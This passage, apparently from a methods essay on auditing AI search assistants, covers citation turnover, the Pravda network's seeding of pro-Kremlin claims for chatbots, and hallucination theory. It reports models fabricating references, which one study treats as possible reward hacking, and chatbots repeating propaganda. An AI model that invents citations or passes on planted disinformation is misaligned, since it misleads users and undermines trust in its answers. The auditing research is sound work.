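| Biased | 33.3% | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Malicious | 33.3% | 24% | 20% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 17.7% | 100% | 18.2% |

The overall rate rises by only half a point. The formula splits this into −3.1 points from the easier mix and +3.6 points from higher failure rates within the types. The within-type part would be 4.0 points with the first wave's shares and 3.2 with the second wave's. The formula averages the two, which again divides the interaction between the mix and within-type parts.

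The 3.6 points still combine the effects of the model and the corpus. They also include any change in difficulty within a type, such as neutral questions covering more obscure events than before. Using narrower types reduces this problem but leaves fewer answers in each. With a fixed panel, the mix part is zero because the questions stay the same.

### Using the dates of updates

If the company publishes the date of an update, an evaluator can look for a jump on that date. This is an interrupted time series. The usual model fits one line before the update at time $t_0$ and another after it:

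$$F(t)=a+bt+c\,D_t+d\,(t-t_0)\,D_t$$

$D_t$ is 0 before the update and 1 afterwards, $c$ is the jump and $d$ is the change in slope. The slope $b$ captures gradual change already under way, such as a slowly worsening corpus, so the evaluator doesn't attribute it to the update.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 100 answers a day for 30 days on each side of the update and a failure rate near 20%, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.0 point. The jump $c$ has a standard error of 2.1 points, because calculating it requires estimating where each line stood on the day of the update.

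A longer series of measurements provides more data but also gives other causes more time to affect the results. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) measured one company's agent repeatedly and found that the largest observed change at an update, on 12 April, was 0.20 standard deviations on an index of the agent's behaviour. Drift that no recorded change explained would typically reach the same size in about five weeks. This estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the drift rate corresponds to times from one to 21 weeks, but it suggests that measurements taken months before an update are a poor baseline for judging its effect.

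A jump in the failure rate on the date of a model update also includes the effects of everything else that changed that day. A company may replace the search engine along with the model, or release the update in the week of an election. One control is to keep testing an old snapshot that searches the live web. If it gets worse on the same day, a change in the web is probably the cause. Questions that need no search, such as arithmetic, are another control, because a change in the corpus shouldn't affect them.

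### When use changes the outcome

Some systems affect the outcomes that evaluators use to judge them, a problem known as performativity. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. When clinicians trust a warning, they book an early follow-up appointment. If the appointment prevents the return, the warning looks like a false alarm.

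Suppose 40 of every 100 flagged patients would return without a follow-up, and that a follow-up halves the risk. If clinicians ignore the model, 40% of its warnings come true. If they follow up half of the flagged patients, 30% do, and if they follow up all of them, 20% do. The model appears to get worse as clinicians act on more of its warnings, and a chart of the observed rate would eventually raise an alarm, even though the model's predictions haven't changed.

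One solution is to assign follow-ups at random with known probabilities and weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the assignment they received. If 80 of the 100 flagged patients get an appointment and 20 don't, about eight of the 20 return. Each of the 20 counts as five patients, which gives the true rate of 40%. If randomising would be unethical, the evaluator can estimate the probabilities from past decisions, but must then assume that the records contain every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The method also fails if clinicians always follow the model, because no flagged patient then goes without an appointment.

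Feng and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of sudden deterioration. When the change affected all patients, a chart that did not correct for the problem was the fastest to signal, because the observed rate had already fallen once the model went into use. In other cases it was among the slowest. The most powerful corrected method checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme, given the patient and the treatment received. It needs no weights, but its result is harder to interpret than a failure rate.

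Search assistants can have a similar effect on their own corpus, because publishers now write pages to attract AI citations. Audits may also contribute. Marc Faddoul, director of AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that articles exposing propaganda sites could push those sites up the search results, since search engines rank pages higher when others mention them.

### How fast the cited sources change

An auditor who can't freeze the corpus can still track it. The simplest measure is the overlap between the sets of pages $A$ and $B$ that the system cited in two waves:

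$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Recent measurements of this overlap vary widely. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared runs about two months apart, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) repeated web searches for 2,000 questions from each of two public tests after about three months:

| Pages compared | Time between runs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's model with web search, cited pages (Chen and Koudas) | Same day | 15% |
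| Google's ordinary results | About two months | 45% |
| Google's AI Overviews | About two months | 18% |
| Top three search results, two sets of questions | About three months | 47% and 40% |

The pages cited by the model behind ChatGPT differed more between two runs on the same day than ordinary search results did two months apart. The model rewrites the question into new searches for every answer, and the searches from two same-day runs overlapped by only 2.7%. Search tools also add some variation. *DR Tulu* (2025) found that identical queries returned different results even when sent almost at the same time, and more so a week apart. A low overlap between waves is therefore weak evidence of a changed corpus unless the auditor also measures the overlap within a wave. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) reports that 67% of cited addresses turned over between 5 and 6 June, but this figure includes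 both real change and random variation.

Chen and Koudas separated the two by pooling many answers. They sent 651 questions about US home internet to three engines every day for 90 days and counted how often each page was cited in each fortnight. Within a fortnight, 63% to 67% of the variation between pages of the same website was repeatable. The share still common to two fortnights then fell:

| Engine | Two weeks later | Ten weeks later |
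|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 14% |
| Gemini | 47% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 22% | 0% |

For ChatGPT, about three fifths of the repeatable pattern remained after two weeks and about a fifth after ten weeks. The Perplexity figures are less informative because Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers. The study used small models and commercial questions, so news sources may change at a different speed.

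The sources a system retrieves can change even when the web doesn't, because the search provider can update its ranking without notice, as *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) points out. The search index may also lag behind the web. In an experiment described in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers published 27 articles and then deleted them. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, still cited deleted content on days 12 to 15.

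High turnover doesn't necessarily mean more failures. In the three-month experiment in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the models stayed the same, and the share of wrong results among those the system accepted remained below its target, though it could still have risen within that limit. The runs in *Characterizing Web Search* also covered similar topics, even though they cited different pages.

Turnover also depends on the question. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) reports that a research assistant given the same questions twice repeated 21 of its 22 original references for one question but only 13 of 38 for another. The age of sources also varies by question. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), 61% of the dated pages cited for time-sensitive questions were less than 30 days old, compared with 32% overall.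 An audit that adds more questions about current events will find younger sources even if the search engine hasn't changed, so auditors should compare overlap and age within each question type.

### The Pravda network

Auditors can also track the share of answers that cite unreliable sites. The best-known test case is the Pravda network, nearly 300 sites that republish pro-Kremlin claims. Marchl and colleagues report that it published 6.3 million articles in 2025. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes its aim as influencing chatbots rather than persuading readers directly.

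In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes that this shows successful manipulation. Its researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025. Of the 416 answers, only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or alongside conflicting reports. The researchers attribute such answers to data voids, which are topics with few reliable sources.

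The results depended heavily on the type of question:

| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five on narrow claims from Pravda's own stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

An auditor could therefore get any rate from 0% to 13% by changing the mix of prompts. The mix alone probably doesn't explain the gap with NewsGuard's 33%, because even NewsGuard's prompts led to few Pravda citations. The two studies also tested different chatbots, and the researchers argue that NewsGuard counted some answers toward its 33% that flagged a claim as disinformation.

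Later figures don't form a trend either. In 2025, Maristany de las Casas found only two Pravda links in 300 answers to broad questions about the war. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, a group that studies online disinformation, chose topics without mainstream coverage. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. To find out whether the network is gaining influence, an auditor would have to repeat one of these designs with claims of the same age and the same amount of reliable coverage.

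GDI also changed the corpus while keeping the model the same. It blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches and compared 34 matched answers. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the block and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, with 10 without the block and 13 with it. The sample is small. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±22 percentage points. If the result holds up, the same claims may be reaching the model through sites that aren't on the list. A falling share of citations from known propaganda sites would then be poor evidence of a falling failure rate.

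Propaganda can also enter the model itself. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in the November 2024 version of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and about 40,000 a year later. This doesn't prove that any model learned from them. DFRLab got an older Meta model to reproduce an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, but failed to get it to reproduce material from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 archived pages.

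In a two-by-two experiment, a claim learned in training would count as a model effect, although it originally came from the web. Turning off web search helps identify such claims. If a new snapshot repeats a Pravda claim with search off and the old one doesn't, blocking the Pravda network's sites from search results won't be enough to stop the new one from repeating it.

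## What a stable rate says about the cause of failure

Auditors who can't separate the model from its sources by experiment sometimes infer the cause of failures from whether the failure rate changes over time. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics did this with Bing Chat. Its errors continued from week to week, which they took to suggest that the errors were "systemic and not due to temporary circumstances". Helming's press release, *Microsoft's Bing Chat*, adds that the problem persisted across countries and languages.

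A stable failure rate gives the strongest evidence about the cause when it stays the same even though the company has updated the model, new information has appeared on the web, and engineers have tried to repair the fault. If any of the things that changed had been the main cause, the rate should have moved. The cause is therefore probably structural, meaning a feature of the system's design or training that ordinary updates and patches don't change.

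### Deming, Quetelet and Durkheim

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming made this inference a rule of factory management. He taught that if a process shows only common-cause variation, its defects come from the system and the workers can't remove them. He demonstrated this with a bin of white and red beads, with the red beads standing for defects. Suppose 20% of the beads are red and each worker scoops out 50. Each scoop will have 10 red beads on average, and a control chart has limits of about 2 and 18. A worker with 5 red beads and a worker with 15 have therefore done equally good work. The Deming Institute lists ranking such workers among the fallacies that the experiment exposes.

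In *Out of the Crisis*, Deming estimated from experience that 94% of troubles belong to the system, which he called the "responsibility of management" (quoted in Schwinn, *Quality Transformation*, 2018). Managers can therefore change the system, for example by buying better beads in his bead experiment. A stable defect rate shows that the workers aren't the cause, but not that the defects are inevitable. It also doesn't identify the part of the system at fault, since both the beads and the paddles contribute to the variation, as Martin points out in a summary of the experiment.

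In the 1830s the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet drew a similar conclusion from French court records. In the late 1820s, prosecutors brought about 7,000 people a year before the criminal courts, which convicted about 61% of them each year. The offenders were mostly different people each year, so Quetelet concluded that society prepares the crime and the criminal only carries it out. But in 1831 France raised the majority needed for a conviction from seven of the twelve jurors to eight, and the conviction rate fell to 54%. The stable rate had therefore depended partly on a voting rule, not only on French society.

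Émile Durkheim applied the argument to suicide in 1897. National suicide rates were steadier from year to year than general death rates, even though different people died each year. Durkheim inferred from this that the causes were social forces outside the individual.

The German philosopher Moritz Drobisch objected to this reasoning in 1867, arguing that an average only describes what people did and exerts no force on them. In the 1870s the economist Wilhelm Lexis compared the variation in social statistics with what chance alone would produce. Nearly all the series varied more than that, so they were less stable than they had seemed. The sociologist Jack Douglas argued in 1967 that suicide statistics also reflect how officials classify deaths, so a steady rate could come from steady habits of classification. A chatbot's measured failure rate similarly depends on its grader.

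### How much a flat rate should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how strong this evidence is. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that the cause is structural and $R$ the hypothesis that ordinary repairs could remove it. After an audit finds no change in the rate,

$$\frac{P(S\mid\text{no change})}{P(R\mid\text{no change})}=\frac{P(S)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(\text{no change}\mid S)}{P(\text{no change}\mid R)}.$$

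The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the audit provides no evidence about the cause. Under $S$ the true rate stays constant, and a test at the 5% level finds no change 95% of the time. Under $R$ the result depends on what the company tried. If it made $k$ independent repair attempts, each with a chance $r$ of success, and the audit misses a successful repair with probability $\beta$, then

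$$P(\text{no change}\mid R)=0.95\,(1-r)^k+\beta\left[1-(1-r)^k\right].$$

For an evaluator who initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely, the results are:

| Repair attempts | Audit's chance of detecting a successful repair | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the cause is structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 1.0 | 50% |
| Three, each with a 10% chance of success | 80% | 1.3 | 56% |
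| Three, each with a 50% chance of success | 50% | 1.7 | 63% |
| Three, each with a 50% chance of success | 80% | 3.2 | 76% |
| Three, each with a 50% chance of success | 95% | 5.8 | 85% |

If nobody tried to repair the fault, a stable rate doesn't favour either hypothesis, however precisely the auditor measured it. Ordinary updates resemble the second row, because most of them are made for other reasons. A stable rate after serious repair attempts is much stronger evidence, but only if the audit could have detected a successful repair. With an 80% chance of detection, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 4.75 even after a hundred apparently failed attempts, because the audit might have missed a repair that worked.

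The result also depends on the starting probability. An evaluator who began with a 20% probability of a structural cause would reach only 45% in the fourth row. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so three patches that all add the same kind of warning to the system prompt should count as little more than one.

The main Bing Chat audit is close to the first row, because the auditors sent Microsoft their problem prompts only at the end. They argued that if the chatbot had failed because information was missing, its answers should have improved as the elections approached, and they barely did. But the auditors also note that the correct candidates for Hesse were available online from the beginning. Little had changed for that question, so the lack of a trend could not test whether missing information caused the failures. The chatbot's wrong answers when the right ones were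 available are stronger evidence against that explanation, and they would have been just as strong after one day.

The improvements on three topics after the auditors contacted Microsoft are evidence against a structural cause for at least those errors. But the improvements might have come from narrow patches that left a common cause in place.

### Other ways to get a flat rate

The calculation allows for weak data and for a company that repairs nothing, but it assumes that a successful repair lowers the measured rate. That may not happen if, for example, worse web pages or harder questions cancel out the improvement.

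An auditor can also hold the rate steady by accident. Suppose an auditor tries out draft questions on the system before each wave and keeps a set that looks challenging, and the system fails about 30% of that set. When the system improves, the auditor has to write more drafts to find enough hard questions, but the published rate stays at about 30%. Recording the number of discarded drafts would reveal the improvement.

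A company may also tune its system to a target rate. If it considers a failure rate of 5% acceptable, it can respond to each improvement by switching to a cheaper model or relaxing a filter until the rate is back at 5%. The rate then stays at 5% after every repair because of a business decision. Falling costs or faster answers alongside a flat failure rate would be a sign of such tuning.

A constant failure rate can also come from combining many independent sources of failure. Conny Palm and Aleksandr Khintchine showed that when each source produces events rarely, the combined stream approaches a Poisson process with a constant rate. In 1960 Rudolf Drenick applied this idea to complex equipment. If a machine has 1,000 parts that each last about 1,000 days, and an operator replaces each part when it fails, about one part fails per day once the ages of the parts are well mixed. The machine's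 failures look random, although every part fails because it wears out.

Something similar could happen in a chatbot. Suppose 20 new faults appear each week, each adds 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, and engineers fix each one after ten weeks on average. About 200 faults are then active at any time, and the failure rate is about 20%. If the faults arise independently, the number of active faults typically varies by about 14 by chance, which changes the failure rate by about 1.4 percentage points. The rate therefore stays near 20% even though engineers eventually fix every fault.

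The steady supply of new faults may have a structural cause, such as poor testing before release. But the remedy would then be better testing, and no single flaw in the model would explain the 20%. The argument also depends on the faults being small and independent, because an update that introduces 50 at once would cause a visible jump.

Conversely, a changing failure rate does not rule out a structural fault. If a chatbot is always weak on questions about local candidates, its overall failure rate rises before an election, when users ask more such questions, and falls afterwards.

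### Rice's theorem and the Bing Chat report

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics also argue from theory that chatbot errors have structural causes. They cite Rice's theorem, a 1950s result in computability theory. The theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as never printing a wrong date. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

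This rules out a universal checker, but it doesn't imply that any particular program makes mistakes. A program that stores the list of candidates in Hesse and prints it on request gets that question right every time, and a programmer can prove it. A chatbot also doesn't have to decide a property of other programs to answer a question about candidates. Rice's theorem is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0% or 100%, and it can't explain Bing Chat's 31% failure rate or why that rate appears stable. It supports the auditors' narrower point that no software can certify the safety of all other software.

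They add that language models only approximate meaning through patterns of words, so errors are bound to occur. This may be true, but it again implies no particular rate, because an approximation can be good or bad. Their claim that models favour whatever is common in the training data is more useful, because it predicts which questions models will get wrong. This claim fits their observation that Bing Chat often listed the best-known politicians instead of those who were running.

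### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Under certain conditions, the theory does predict a number. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, first consider base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have had no further training.

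Take birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Some people's birthdays appear many times in the training text, some once and most never. The share of birthday statements that concern people mentioned only once is the singleton rate, $sr$. By the Good–Turing argument, which also estimates the chance of meeting a new type of failure, this share approximates the chance that the next birthday statement will be about someone not yet seen. A base model that imitates its training text will produce such statements about as often as the text does. It has no information about the correct dates, so nearly all of them will be wrong. For $N$ training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

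$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; sr-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

where $E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, 364 for birthdays, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18%.

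If this lower bound determined a product's failure rate, the rate could stay steady through many retrainings, because new training text would contain different people but perhaps a similar share who appear only once. But the bound applies to base models that answer from memory, and companies sell models with further training and often with web search. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", since a program that looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) treats the singleton rate as a predictor only for models that are well enough calibrated, and later training can reduce calibration.

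A real failure rate can also be far above the bound. Books and articles usually appear several times in training text, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store these titles.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucinations after further training to how developers grade models. Most popular tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is 30% sure gains 0.3 points on average by guessing, so developers who select for high scores end up with models that guess. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would lose 1.8 points on average. This account predicts that hallucinations will persist while tests reward guessing and decline when they stop, but it doesn't predict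 the rate.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reply in *Incentives or Ontology?* that the cause is the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. They argue that a transformer only continues patterns of text and cannot detect when it lacks a fact, so better incentives would change the style of its errors but not remove them. As evidence, they report that an external program prevented all false answers in their tests by checking claims against a database and blocking those it couldn't confirm.

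That result shows that an external check can work, but it doesn't rule out other methods. Transformers also differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. On a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini gave almost as many correct answers but made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov regard such refusals as just another learned pattern of text, but refusing still lowers the rate of false answers. Their checker would lower it further without changing the transformer.

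*Innovation* (2026) proves a more general limit, assuming that true statements are rare among plausible ones. With high probability, a model that makes statements beyond its training data will produce false ones at a comparable rate, even with a very large amount of data. This ties the failure rate to how far the model goes beyond its training data, which a company can influence. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a constant rate from one version to the next.

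A failure rate can also fall even when the cause is structural. OpenAI's summary of the theory, *Why language models hallucinate*, calls hallucinations a fundamental challenge for all large language models, but also says that GPT-5 has significantly fewer of them.

### The same failures at different companies

A fault in one company's search ranking or system prompt should not affect its competitors' products. Failures that recur in several companies' products are therefore better evidence of a common cause than a stable failure rate at one company.

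Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests:

| Collection of results | Models | Same wrong answer when both models err | Expected if they picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

After adjusting for other features, models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about two percentage points in the first collection and seven in the second. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

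The common cause could be similar training data or methods, but it could also be the test. If the answer key is wrong, all the good models will choose the right answer and appear to make the same mistake. One wrong option may also seem especially plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by asking every model each question five times. It then compares how often two models give the same wrong answer with how often the other models' wrong answers to that question match.

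The choice of measure also matters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of this correlation is automatic, because every forecaster's error depends on the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

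When search assistants from different companies fail in the same way, the cause may be the web pages they draw on. If the only pages about a new rumour are false, several well-designed products could repeat it. Shared failures make a fault at one company a less likely explanation, but they don't show that the models have a common flaw.

### Changing the suspected cause

An evaluator can learn more by changing the suspected cause than by waiting to see whether the rate moves. Suppose a chatbot gets 30% of questions about polls wrong, either because it doesn't find the right page or because it misreads it. The evaluator puts the correct page into the prompt. The failure rate should drop to perhaps 5% if the chatbot was failing to find the page, and stay near 30% if it was misreading it. Six failures in 20 independent questions would then favour misreading by a likelihood ratio of about 650.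 In the earlier table, three serious repair attempts and a good audit gave a ratio of only 3.2.

In the Bing Chat audit, the chatbot often attributed false poll figures to websites that had published the correct ones. This is some evidence that those errors were more likely due to how it used its sources than to a lack of good ones.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, changed how a system handles uncertainty while leaving the model alone. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined to answer. Their published scores imply these results:

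| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

Wrong answers fell by a third for Claude and by about two thirds for the other three models. So the cause of the models' guessing doesn't determine how often a product built on them gives false answers. But if refusals also count as failures, the failure rate rose for all four, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

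*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used 900 questions in law, medicine and science to test how often models invent references. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in versions that had received further training, called post-training. The architecture was the same at both stages, so architecture alone can't explain the difference. Post-trained models also cite more sources, which gives them more chances to invent one.

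Naboulsi then kept each model fixed and changed only the prompt. Asking for citations increased fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the three original base models. The difference between the two effects was 48 percentage points across twelve models, and 42 points with three more models included. Asking for an equally long answer without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

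These results still don't show that post-training rewards caused the fabrication. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the temptation to invent a source was greatest, but it didn't. The models may have been following the instruction to cite something. Testing whether the reward was the cause would require changing it during training.

### Which questions fail

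A fixed panel of questions can distinguish a lasting fault from a series of temporary ones. The evaluator runs the panel twice on one day and again three months later, then counts how many of the original failures recur. For 1,000 questions and a constant failure rate of 30%, three different causes would give these results:

| Cause of the failures | Original failures | Fail again the same day | Fail again three months later |
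|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting faults | 300 | 237 | 237 |
| Temporary faults, replaced by unrelated ones | 300 | 237 | 90 |
| An equal chance of failure on every question | 300 | 90 | 90 |

The first two rows assume a correlation of 0.7 between same-day results on the same question. Some questions are harder than others for any system, so in practice the number in the second row would probably not fall all the way to 90.

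Repeated failure on the same questions doesn't prove a structural cause. The company may never have tried to fix the problem, or the answer key may be wrong. The evidence is stronger if the system still fails those questions after a repair that should have helped. A structural cause, such as the way the system picks its words, can also produce an equal chance of failure on every question.

The test procedure can itself create patterns in a model's failures. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no groups of questions that one model got right or wrong together when its answers were drawn independently. Such groups appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same example questions in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mainly on one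 small model. Evaluators should therefore draw each answer independently and vary the order of the options.

The content of the wrong answers can narrow down the cause further. When the auditors asked Bing Chat about the election in Hesse, it frequently named Volker Bouffier, who had retired from politics more than a year earlier. A recurring error like this suggests outdated information in the training data or on the web, which a company could correct. When the auditors repeatedly asked about scandals involving candidates, the chatbot never invented the same story twice. This looks more like the guessing described by Kalai and colleagues, who asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, although they had told it to answer only if it knew.
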